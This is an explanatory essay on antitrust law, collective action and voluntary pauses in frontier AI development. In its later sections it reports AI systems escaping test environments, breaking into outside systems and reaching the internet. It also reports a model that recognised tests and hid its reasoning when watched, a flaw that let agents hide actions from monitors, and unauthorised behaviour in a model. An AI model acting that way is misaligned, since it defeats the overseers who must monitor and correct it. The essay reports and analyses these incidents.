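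### Whether a rule that helps incumbents is a bad rule

A safety rule may be worth having even if it helps the largest companies. Yandle's bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws whether or not Sunday drinking did harm. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Hygiene and labour rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, and they may somewhat reduce the number of restaurants, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 and the public is better off with the rules. Restaurants are much cheaper to start than frontier AI developers, though, so the comparison doesn't show that AI would stay as competitive.

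Stephen Ryan's *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012) found that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act made it more expensive to open a cement plant in the United States, which protected existing producers and cost the product market at least $810 million. That sum excludes the value of cleaner air, which can also be large. Judging the amendments requires comparing the two, and judging a frontier AI law likewise requires comparing the competition it prevents with the harm it prevents. A law that only produced paperwork would not justify any lost competition, but one that stopped even a single incident on the scale of the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe, which begins at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, could justify a good deal of it.

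Sacks considers the loss of competition a danger in itself, because he thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei also fears concentrated power, and says that neither governments nor companies can safely control the technology alone. They disagree partly about whether a safety agency would restrain the leading companies or strengthen them.

Lawmakers can reduce the benefit to incumbents without giving up the audit. If developers paid 0.1% of revenue into a common fund for evaluators, the $65 billion company in the invented example would contribute $65 million and the $600 million company $600,000. Anthropic's framework mentions pooled funding as a way to keep evaluators independent, and proposes penalties that rise with global revenue. Such a levy would remove most of the audit's fixed cost, but developers would still have to wait for approval, and publishers of open-weight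 models would still be unable to recall models they had released.

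## Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The second of Amodei's three steps relies on frontier developers agreeing to common limits rather than on Congress, which could order them all to slow down at once. American courts have been suspicious of agreements between competitors, whatever the companies' motives, since Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890.

Suppose two AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models and earn $15 billion from customers, for a profit of $5 billion each. They agree to slow down, and each cuts its spending to $4 billion. Customers will pay less for models that improve slowly, so each company's revenue falls to $13 billion, but its profit rises to $9 billion. Customers get worse models than competition would have given them, whether the chief executives agreed to slow down because they feared a catastrophe or because they wanted to spend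 less. This hypothetical example leaves out any disaster that the slowdown prevents, and much of the legal difficulty is about whether a court may count that benefit.

Regulators have pursued carmakers over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American manufacturers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting fault. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The technology in those cases would have protected the public, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would hold back technology that its members consider dangerous. But if AI developers agreed to move at the same pace, a developer with better safeguards than its rivals might have less reason to introduce them early.

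### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". To win a case, a plaintiff must show that:

1. at least two separate companies made an agreement, which need not be written or secret;
2. the agreement restrains trade unreasonably;
3. it affects commerce between American states or with other countries.

A customer who sues for damages must also show a loss caused by the reduction in competition. Frontier developers sell nationwide, so the third element is easy to prove, and a case about pacing would depend on the first two. Customers who win receive three times their losses from the company. The Justice Department can also prosecute deliberate violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years.

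Courts decide in two ways whether a restraint is unreasonable. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The standard example is price-fixing, but the category also includes agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a safety rationale is unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court classifies as a bare restriction on output.

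A court might not classify it that way. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court called limits on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Act forbids. It still applied the rule of reason, because teams can't play a season without agreeing on some rules, though the football association lost. That exception fits AI developers poorly, since they can build models without agreeing on anything. But a pacing agreement would limit how fast models improve, not how much access to them a company sells, and judges are less likely to condemn an unfamiliar kind of restraint automatically.

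### The engineers' safety defence

Escaping the per se rule might not help much, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before the two could discuss fees. The society argued that bidding would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that, even under the rule of reason, a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that "competition itself is unreasonable". The Court reasoned that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, because cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other products can do serious harm.

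Amodei defends pacing much as the engineers defended their bidding ban, by arguing that competition leads people to neglect safety. The ban covered every project, however simple, while the checkpoints he proposes would apply only to models with specified dangerous abilities. That narrower scope would reduce the harm to competition, but the Court objected to the kind of justification the engineers gave, and a narrower agreement with the same justification would still have that problem.

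Some safety measures do help competition. Customers can rarely judge whether a model is safe, and a common test lets them compare models. A court could count that as a benefit under the rule of reason. Protecting Hugging Face from another company's escaped agents benefits a bystander but does not help competition in the market for AI models. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the engineers' case to argue that officials should not offset lost competition with benefits of that sort. The expert adds that if safety counted, officials might then weigh many other social and economic goals.

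### The dispute over a waiver

Congress can make the exception if courts will not. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and compared this to cooperation among airlines.

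Altman and Amodei could both be right, because discussing safety is legally different from agreeing on pace. Competitors can usually discuss a security flaw without a waiver, but they probably need one to agree on how fast to develop their models. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" understates what his second step would involve.

Gomez's phrase "a cartel by any other name" describes an agreement on pace better than it describes a conversation about software flaws. His complaint that a few companies would write the rules applies to both, even if those companies would gain nothing from slowing down.

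Competition officials from both parties have also opposed an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called for deep suspicion of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he said this was his personal opinion. He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Sacks also suspects regulatory capture. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects similar views from two Biden-era officials. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, considers existing law sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products and that the law already permits legitimate work on safety. Kanter's point is persuasive for flaws that a company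 can fix in its own product, but less so for a race in which, as Amodei sees it, each company cuts safety work because the others do.

Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, invited the developers to bring him their concerns. On 17 September he said that none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Three weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown. This goes much further than a waiver for conversations, and it makes Gomez's suspicion look more reasonable than Amodei's original wording did. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they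 also want the companies to hold safety talks, under a structure they propose.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in the federal court for Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes their subscriptions worth less. They seek triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial, according to Stan (2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

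The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' posts as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they date the coordination to July and cite the employees' joint statement. The plaintiffs also use the waiver dispute as evidence, arguing that Amodei's request shows the companies understood the legal risk and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. On this reasoning, asking for permission counts as evidence against a company, which would discourage others from asking.

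The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an objection close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they do not claim that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies control its safety.

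Plaintiffs would first have to prove an agreement, which is difficult because none of the executives' endorsements set a rate of progress or a date. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself. The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably the weeks of talks that Lehane described, although he said the talks were about safety.

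Plaintiffs must also prove that they were harmed. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent ruling by Judge Rita Lin against consumers who said that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation. The consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The subscribers in *Buist* would need to show that better models would have reached them sooner. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced might help them show this, but only if the delays resulted from the alleged agreement rather than from each company's own decision.

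The Legal 500 reported no ruling in the case as of 8 November. If the subscribers lose because they can't prove an agreement or a loss, that won't make pacing agreements any more lawful.

### From shared warnings to a cap on computing

Suppose a developer tells its rivals how its agents escaped from a test environment. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law, and Mondaq considers AI incident reports similar. A court would ask whether the companies shared only technical details, such as the flaw and the fix. A developer that added "so we are postponing our next model until March" would be revealing a product decision. The court might also ask who received the warning. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum, through which six large companies share such information, has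 no startup members and does not include SpaceXAI.

A common testing standard carries somewhat more risk, because the companies that write the test can use it against competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential American fire-safety code and vote to keep plastic pipes out of it. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel producers were not immune from antitrust liability, even though the association had debated a real question about toxic fumes. Developers of closed models could outvote publishers of open-weight models in the same way. A court would consider whether the standard rested on technical evidence, whether all affected companies could take part, and whether a company remained free to ignore it.

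Members lose that last freedom if they agree not to release or continue training a model that fails. The standard then becomes a checkpoint like the one Amodei suggests, and a conditional limit on output. Its defenders could argue that it restrains only dangerous models and rewards companies for solving the safety problem. But the companies would still jointly decide when a competing product could reach customers, and the engineers' case would weigh against their safety defence.

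Parallel pauses are lawful if each company decides alone, even after watching its competitors, but that independence is hard to prove afterwards. A company that announces "we will pause for six weeks because our model failed a test" has given its own reason. If it instead announces "we will pause for six weeks if Google does", it is making an offer, and the FTC sometimes acts against such offers even if nobody accepts them. In 2010, for example, it accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices. Safety advocates may want this sort of conditional promise because it lets a company offer to slow down without having to do so alone.

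An agreed cap on training compute carries the most legal risk of these arrangements. It restricts an input that every developer needs, and it applies even to a model that has passed every safety test. The companies could defend it as a minor part of a larger joint project, such as shared safety research, but only if the project needed the cap. If the purpose was only to slow everyone down, a court could hold the cap illegal per se, or apply the rule of reason and reject the safety defence. Amodei thinks limits on inputs are easier to evade than checkpoints, which would also make the cap one of the weaker forms of pacing.

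### Lawful ways to coordinate

Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government in advance. But the Act generally doesn't cover promises to restrict a member's research outside the joint project. Developers could therefore use it to build a shared safety laboratory, but not to agree that each would train its own models more slowly.

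A company unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too long when a threat is urgent. It also argues that fear of antitrust liability has already hampered cooperation against distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its outputs. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Anthropic had earlier asked only for guidance, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Guidance might persuade a judge, but it can't stop customers from suing, and *Buist* shows how quickly they may do so.

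In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined a range of proposals for cooperation and looked for ways to structure it so that it conflicts less with competition law. One proposal was OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. The paper predates the present dispute, but that promise goes further than anything the chief executives endorsed in September, because one company would stop competing entirely.

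*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause the relevant work and notify the others, who pause similar work too. They resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure;
- the developers agree in advance to pause together;
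- they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests;
- the law requires testing and pausing.

Competition law can treat the same pause very differently depending on how it comes about. Companies may lawfully pause if each decides independently. An agreement to pause together could violate the Sherman Act, even if the companies hire a common auditor, because they have still promised one another to stop. A legal requirement avoids this problem, since a company that obeys a law hasn't made an agreement with its competitors. Companies may even lobby together for such a law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1961 in a case about railroads that campaigned against truckers. Developers would therefore face much less antitrust risk if they asked Congress for a cap on training compute than if they privately agreed to the same cap.

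Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues in The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* that people would distrust a slowdown less if a government had called for it. A government call would answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules only if the leading companies did not also dominate the drafting.

Congress could also authorise limited private coordination. In July, before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). According to a summary from Schiff's office, companies could share information and help one another against covered AI security risks such as theft and distillation. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together and would carry the burden of proving that they qualified. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal,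 and the Attorney General could seek a court order against companies that abused the exemption, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, a House sponsor.

According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, the bill would also cover "limited delays or restrictions" that address the defined risks. If that is right, developers might be able to postpone releases together while they deal with a specific threat. An open-ended slowdown would be much less likely to qualify. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

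The Democrats who will then control both chambers appear more interested in mandatory rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Developers could comply without an antitrust exemption, but the reported changes would not limit how fast they develop AI.

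The Justice Department's new AI guidance, issued on 3 December, is a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will judge a company's internal controls (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*), which is a separate question from what competitors may agree to. In September, Woodward said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI threats. An update could clarify which warnings developers may share, but the 2014 statement concerns technical information and would have to be extended well beyond that to cover an agreement on the pace of development.

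## Why companies do not simply slow down on their own

Antitrust law limits what AI companies may agree to, but each is free to slow down on its own. Accelerationists and safety-focused critics both ask why the companies that call for a slower pace don't slow down themselves.

### The same question from both camps

Sacks asked it most bluntly, in the post of 13 September that Townhall (2026) reproduces. His argument runs as follows:

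1. Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most capable AI, by market share, revenue growth and the quality of their models. They also claim that recursive self-improvement is widening their lead.
2. They can therefore slow the frontier by slowing their own work. They need no permission, no suspension of antitrust law, no approval process that replaces product liability, and no evaluators to police competitors who are behind them anyway.
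3. Slowing down would be good business. A model that enabled a damaging cyberattack would expose its developer to enormous claims, and customers already punish unpredictable models.
4. If the two companies demand their preferred regulation as the price of slowing down, it will look like "blackmail of the public and the political system".
5. If they slow down without it, they will earn goodwill for the next debate. If they don't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an election-season "psyop".

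Sacks admitted that he cannot see what the companies see in their laboratories, and said he would support a slowdown if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He also thought it would allow a more intelligent discussion of regulation than Senator Bernie Sanders's call to "shut it all down".

After accusing the companies in his post of wanting to form a cartel, Sacks told them, ambiguously, that the simplest way to avoid creating superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". The *Buist* plaintiffs allege that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down. To stay within the law, each company would have to decide alone, without a promise from the other, and its decision would depend on what it expected the other to do.

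The Argentine news site Infobae made the safety-focused version of the complaint. It considered Amodei's September essay the industry's best case so far for slowing down, but noted that the essay never said Anthropic would do so. According to Infobae, the company had committed only to being watched, and would keep training as fast as the race required, "now with witnesses", until rivals and governments acted.

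Sacks would take a company's failure to slow down on its own as proof of a hidden motive. Infobae instead accepts that a company that slows down alone loses its advantage to those that don't. It quotes Coxon, the scientist who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the problem is the institution and not the people in it.

### The collective action problem

The companies' answer resembles Infobae's. In their July statement, reprinted by thezvi, employees of the frontier developers said each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate. They describe a collective action problem, in which everyone would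 be better off if all acted together but each has a reason not to act.

In this payoff table, two hypothetical frontier developers, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's. The numbers are invented and stand for everything the companies care about, including profit and safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
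| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, two companies would end up racing even if both sincerely wanted a slowdown.

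Now lower the gain from racing alone from 4 to 2.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B, so if both companies expect a slowdown, or both expect a race, neither gains by doing otherwise. This is an assurance problem, because each company will slow down if it is confident enough that the other will. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down gives A 3*p* on average, while racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. In the first table, racing is better however confident A is, because it gives A an average of 1 + 3*p*, compared with 3*p* for slowing down.

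If the first table is right, embedding outside evaluators at Anthropic will not by itself persuade OpenAI to slow down. If the second is right, it may be enough, as long as the evaluators can confirm that Anthropic has slowed down.

OpenAI has described its position as close to an assurance problem. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It therefore decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Such disclosures would help companies that are willing to slow down if others do, but would do much less for companies that prefer to race whatever their rivals do.

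### Which table fits the leading companies

The payoffs depend first on how far ahead the leaders are. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are level and Google is three months behind. If both leaders stopped while Google continued at its usual speed, they would lose half their lead in six weeks and all of it in three months. Sacks's duopoly could therefore slow down briefly and stay ahead, but not indefinitely. Because the two leaders are level, either would fall behind the other if it slowed down alone.

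Automated research could make a company that pauses fall further behind. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, that competitor might make several months' progress during the same pause. Sacks cites recursive self-improvement as a reason the leaders have room to slow down. Recursive self-improvement helps them against companies that are far behind, but it also makes each leader more afraid of stopping while the other continues.

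Liability works in the opposite direction, and it is Sacks's best argument. In the first table, racing is worth 1 more than slowing down, whatever the other company does. Suppose that racing also brings an expected cost of 2 in lawsuits and lost customers. A would then get 2 by racing alone and −1 if both raced, so slowing down would be better in either case and A would need no assurance about B. When Sacks claims that restraint is good business, he is in effect claiming that this cost is large enough to outweigh the gain from racing. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gives him some support in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, saying that people need agents they can trust and that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling".

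That calculation assumes that a company faces the same liability whether or not its rival races. But courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care partly by what others in its industry do. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, an American court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that most tug companies did not provide. Still, a developer that raced while its main rival slowed down would look more reckless than if both raced with similar safeguards. If liability lowered a lone racer's payoff by 2 but did not affect payoffs when both raced, the first table would turn into the second, and each company would again need assurance that the other would slow down.

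Liability also deters a company only up to what it can pay. A developer worth $50 billion has little more financial reason to prevent an accident that costs $500 billion than one that costs $50 billion, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, calls liability a vital tool but says it isn't enough on its own, because "the incentives do not line up". Amodei agrees and wants regulation as well. He also says that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from liability claims, which answers Sacks's complaint that the approval process would replace product liability.

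The table that fits therefore depends on how long the slowdown lasts. After a security breach, a company may well gain by stopping for two weeks, even if its competitors continue. If it stopped for six months, it could lose the lead, and it would want to know what the others were doing. If AI could soon automate all research, even good assurances might not be enough, because a company that broke its word for a few weeks might never need its rivals' cooperation again.

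### Pausing first and watching the response

Both tables show a one-time decision, but companies can reconsider every few months, which gives them a way to reward restraint. In the first table, a company that races while the other slows down gains 1 for that period. If the other company then races too, the first gets 2 less in every later period than it would have if both had kept slowing down.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a plan that takes advantage of this. A frontier developer would announce that it had stopped capability research, on terms that suited its own teams, and would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If other developers did not pause in response, it would resume training.

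The first table gives a rough idea of whether the attempt is worthwhile. If A slows down for one period while B races, A gets 0 instead of 1. If B then joins for four periods, A gets 3 instead of 1 in each period, a total gain of 8. A should try it if it thinks the chance of B joining is better than one in eight. But this assumes that B does not build a permanent lead during the first period, which is harder to defend given the prospect of fully automated research.

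The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against unilateral pauses. Irving replies that the alternative, a promise to pause if others do, would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies seldom do. Tech Trenches is harsher about an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, calling it one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A unilateral pause at least takes effect, but a company might need legal advice before announcing that it will resume unless its rivals follow, since regulators could read that as an invitation to agree. A pause with a fixed end date would carry less of that risk.

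Altman accepts part of Sacks's case for acting alone. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that he wrote on 14 September that competitive pressure among American companies should not justify recklessness, and that companies should first do what they can by themselves. He thought governments were most needed for international coordination. On this view, the dilemma is a reason to want common rules, but companies should still act before those rules exist.

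### What the companies might gain from alarm

The companies' behaviour looked bad in the days after the September essay. El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* reports that two days after endorsing a slower pace, Musk announced a series of Grok models from 4.7 to 5, while Altman promised a big launch that week and six more at OpenAI's developer conference. The columnist blames incentives and does not think the executives were lying. The first table supports this explanation because it shows that a sincere company would race too. Sacks's test cannot distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one if both would fail it.

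Huang suspects AI laboratories of preparing to sell security products, and he thinks the alarm is profitable. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked at a conference in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express. This is plausible for cybersecurity, where a model that can break into a computer system may also be good at finding the flaws that let attackers in, and a customer frightened by one product might buy another from the same company.

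The incidents of 2026 fit this theory less well. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI did not choose when the alarm began. KTVU reports that Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins at three companies only after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries. A company that wanted to advertise its model's dangerous abilities would probably have disclosed them without being asked. Huang's theory also does little to explain why a company would delay models it hopes to sell.

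Anthropic's stock-market listing is better evidence of a conflict of interest. Its shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion according to KTVU. The Russian magazine Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* puts the amount at $107.3 billion and says the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. With so much money at stake, Anthropic had a strong reason to appear powerful and responsible in the months before the sale, as Burry suspected.

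But warnings about AI could also frighten investors, because they make strict regulation more likely. Outlook India, writing before the listing, found no evidence that Amodei had timed his September essay to help it. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October also listed the delay to its next model among the risks to investors, warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so this passage is more reliable than a blog post. It also shows that Anthropic had the delay in mind before the shares were sold.

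The share price is inconclusive evidence of how investors view a delay. It rose about 7% on the morning Amodei published his second essay, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy the shares. Tech Trenches reasonably concludes from the rise that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a cost, but they had known since October about a delay of more than a month and might already have taken it into account.

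A company may also call for regulation to forestall something harsher. As Sacks's reference to Sanders suggests, an AI company might prefer audits and a modest speed limit if voters are frightened enough to demand a complete stop. There is evidence that businesses behave this way. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that American companies reduced their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, and the threat of regulation was therefore greater. A company that acts to avoid a law can thus still do some of what the law would have required.

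Anthropic's proposals seem intended to do more than forestall tougher rules. Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he opposes using it to weaken liability. A company that wanted the mildest possible law would more likely ask Congress to override state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Anthropic might still prefer its proposed rules to a halt in AI development, but that would be consistent with Amodei's stated view that a halt is undesirable.

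### What motive proves

A company can profit from a claim that is true. A manufacturer of smoke alarms benefits when people fear fires, but whether a particular house is likely to burn depends on its wiring. Similarly, whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet should be judged by evidence about the agents, not by Anthropic's listing.

A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word. Anyone can examine the public reports on the Hugging Face attack, and the victim has its own records. Few people can check how fast unreleased models are improving, or whether a company delayed a training run because of safety concerns or because its computers weren't ready. On those questions, readers have good reason to trust Anthropic less than a disinterested source. Huang's claim that the danger is exaggerated calls for the same caution, since his company sells the chips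 that a race requires.

Those who know the executives often believe they are sincere. Drawing on his experience as a technology reporter, Reed Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". The safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but he called the company's mission hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a solvable problem and its work makes building AI seem acceptable for everyone. Sincerity would answer Huang's objection, but Shapira objects to what the company does.

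Actions can be better evidence than either side's opinion of the other. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains that an action reveals a hidden quality when it is more expensive for those who lack that quality. Suppose a delay earns an AI company goodwill worth $1 billion and costs it $3 billion in lost sales. A company that cares only about money will not delay. One that also values the reduction in risk at $4 billion will, so outsiders can learn something about its priorities from the delay. If the delay costs only $500 million, both companies will accept it, and outsiders learn nothing from it.

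Restraint is a convincing signal only if the company gives up more than it expects to get back in goodwill, sales or avoided lawsuits, and if outsiders can see that the restraint happened. A company that announces a pause but still releases its products on schedule may have given up very little, and a company that stops because its security has failed may just be making a necessary repair.

### The restraint companies showed in 2026

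Both leaders held something back during the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That four-month delay is the longest either company has described. However, the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own. Delaying a release costs money, but it does not necessarily slow the development of the next model, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

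After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and is scored. The pause affected only some of Anthropic's training, while OpenAI had stopped a larger part of its work on its latest models.

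The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but OpenAI then released Astra in September, before the outside testers could say whether it was safe. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, Astra recognized that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She considers the pause expensive and admirable but concludes that the companies cannot be trusted to slow down on their own.

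A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The company found and fixed real problems in only 11 days, which supports Amodei's claim that developers can now make good use of a delay.

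Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed all the repairs. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

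On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. This probably cost more than the training pause, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and now could not sell it. But a model that exceeds its instructions would also be a liability to its seller, so Sacks could reasonably cite the decision as an example of the good business he had recommended two weeks earlier.

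Competitors continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay and two days into OpenAI's pause, and followed it with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. If that is right, Google is closer to the frontier than Sacks's word "duopoly" suggests. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", yet Google announced no delay comparable to OpenAI's.

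These releases show that a company which stops cannot count on the others to stop too. They do not prove that anyone exploited OpenAI's pause, because developers finish most of a model's training well before they sell it. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not published an estimate.

The pauses weaken Sacks's accusation. Both companies held back work or products without receiving the waiver or legislation he accused them of demanding in return, and OpenAI stopped training again a week after his post. By his own test, they have earned some goodwill. The pauses do not show that the companies' motives are altruistic, because most of the restraint followed a security failure, and a company interested only in profit might have made the same repairs. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is somewhat better evidence of altruism, since Amodei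 says no incident prompted it.

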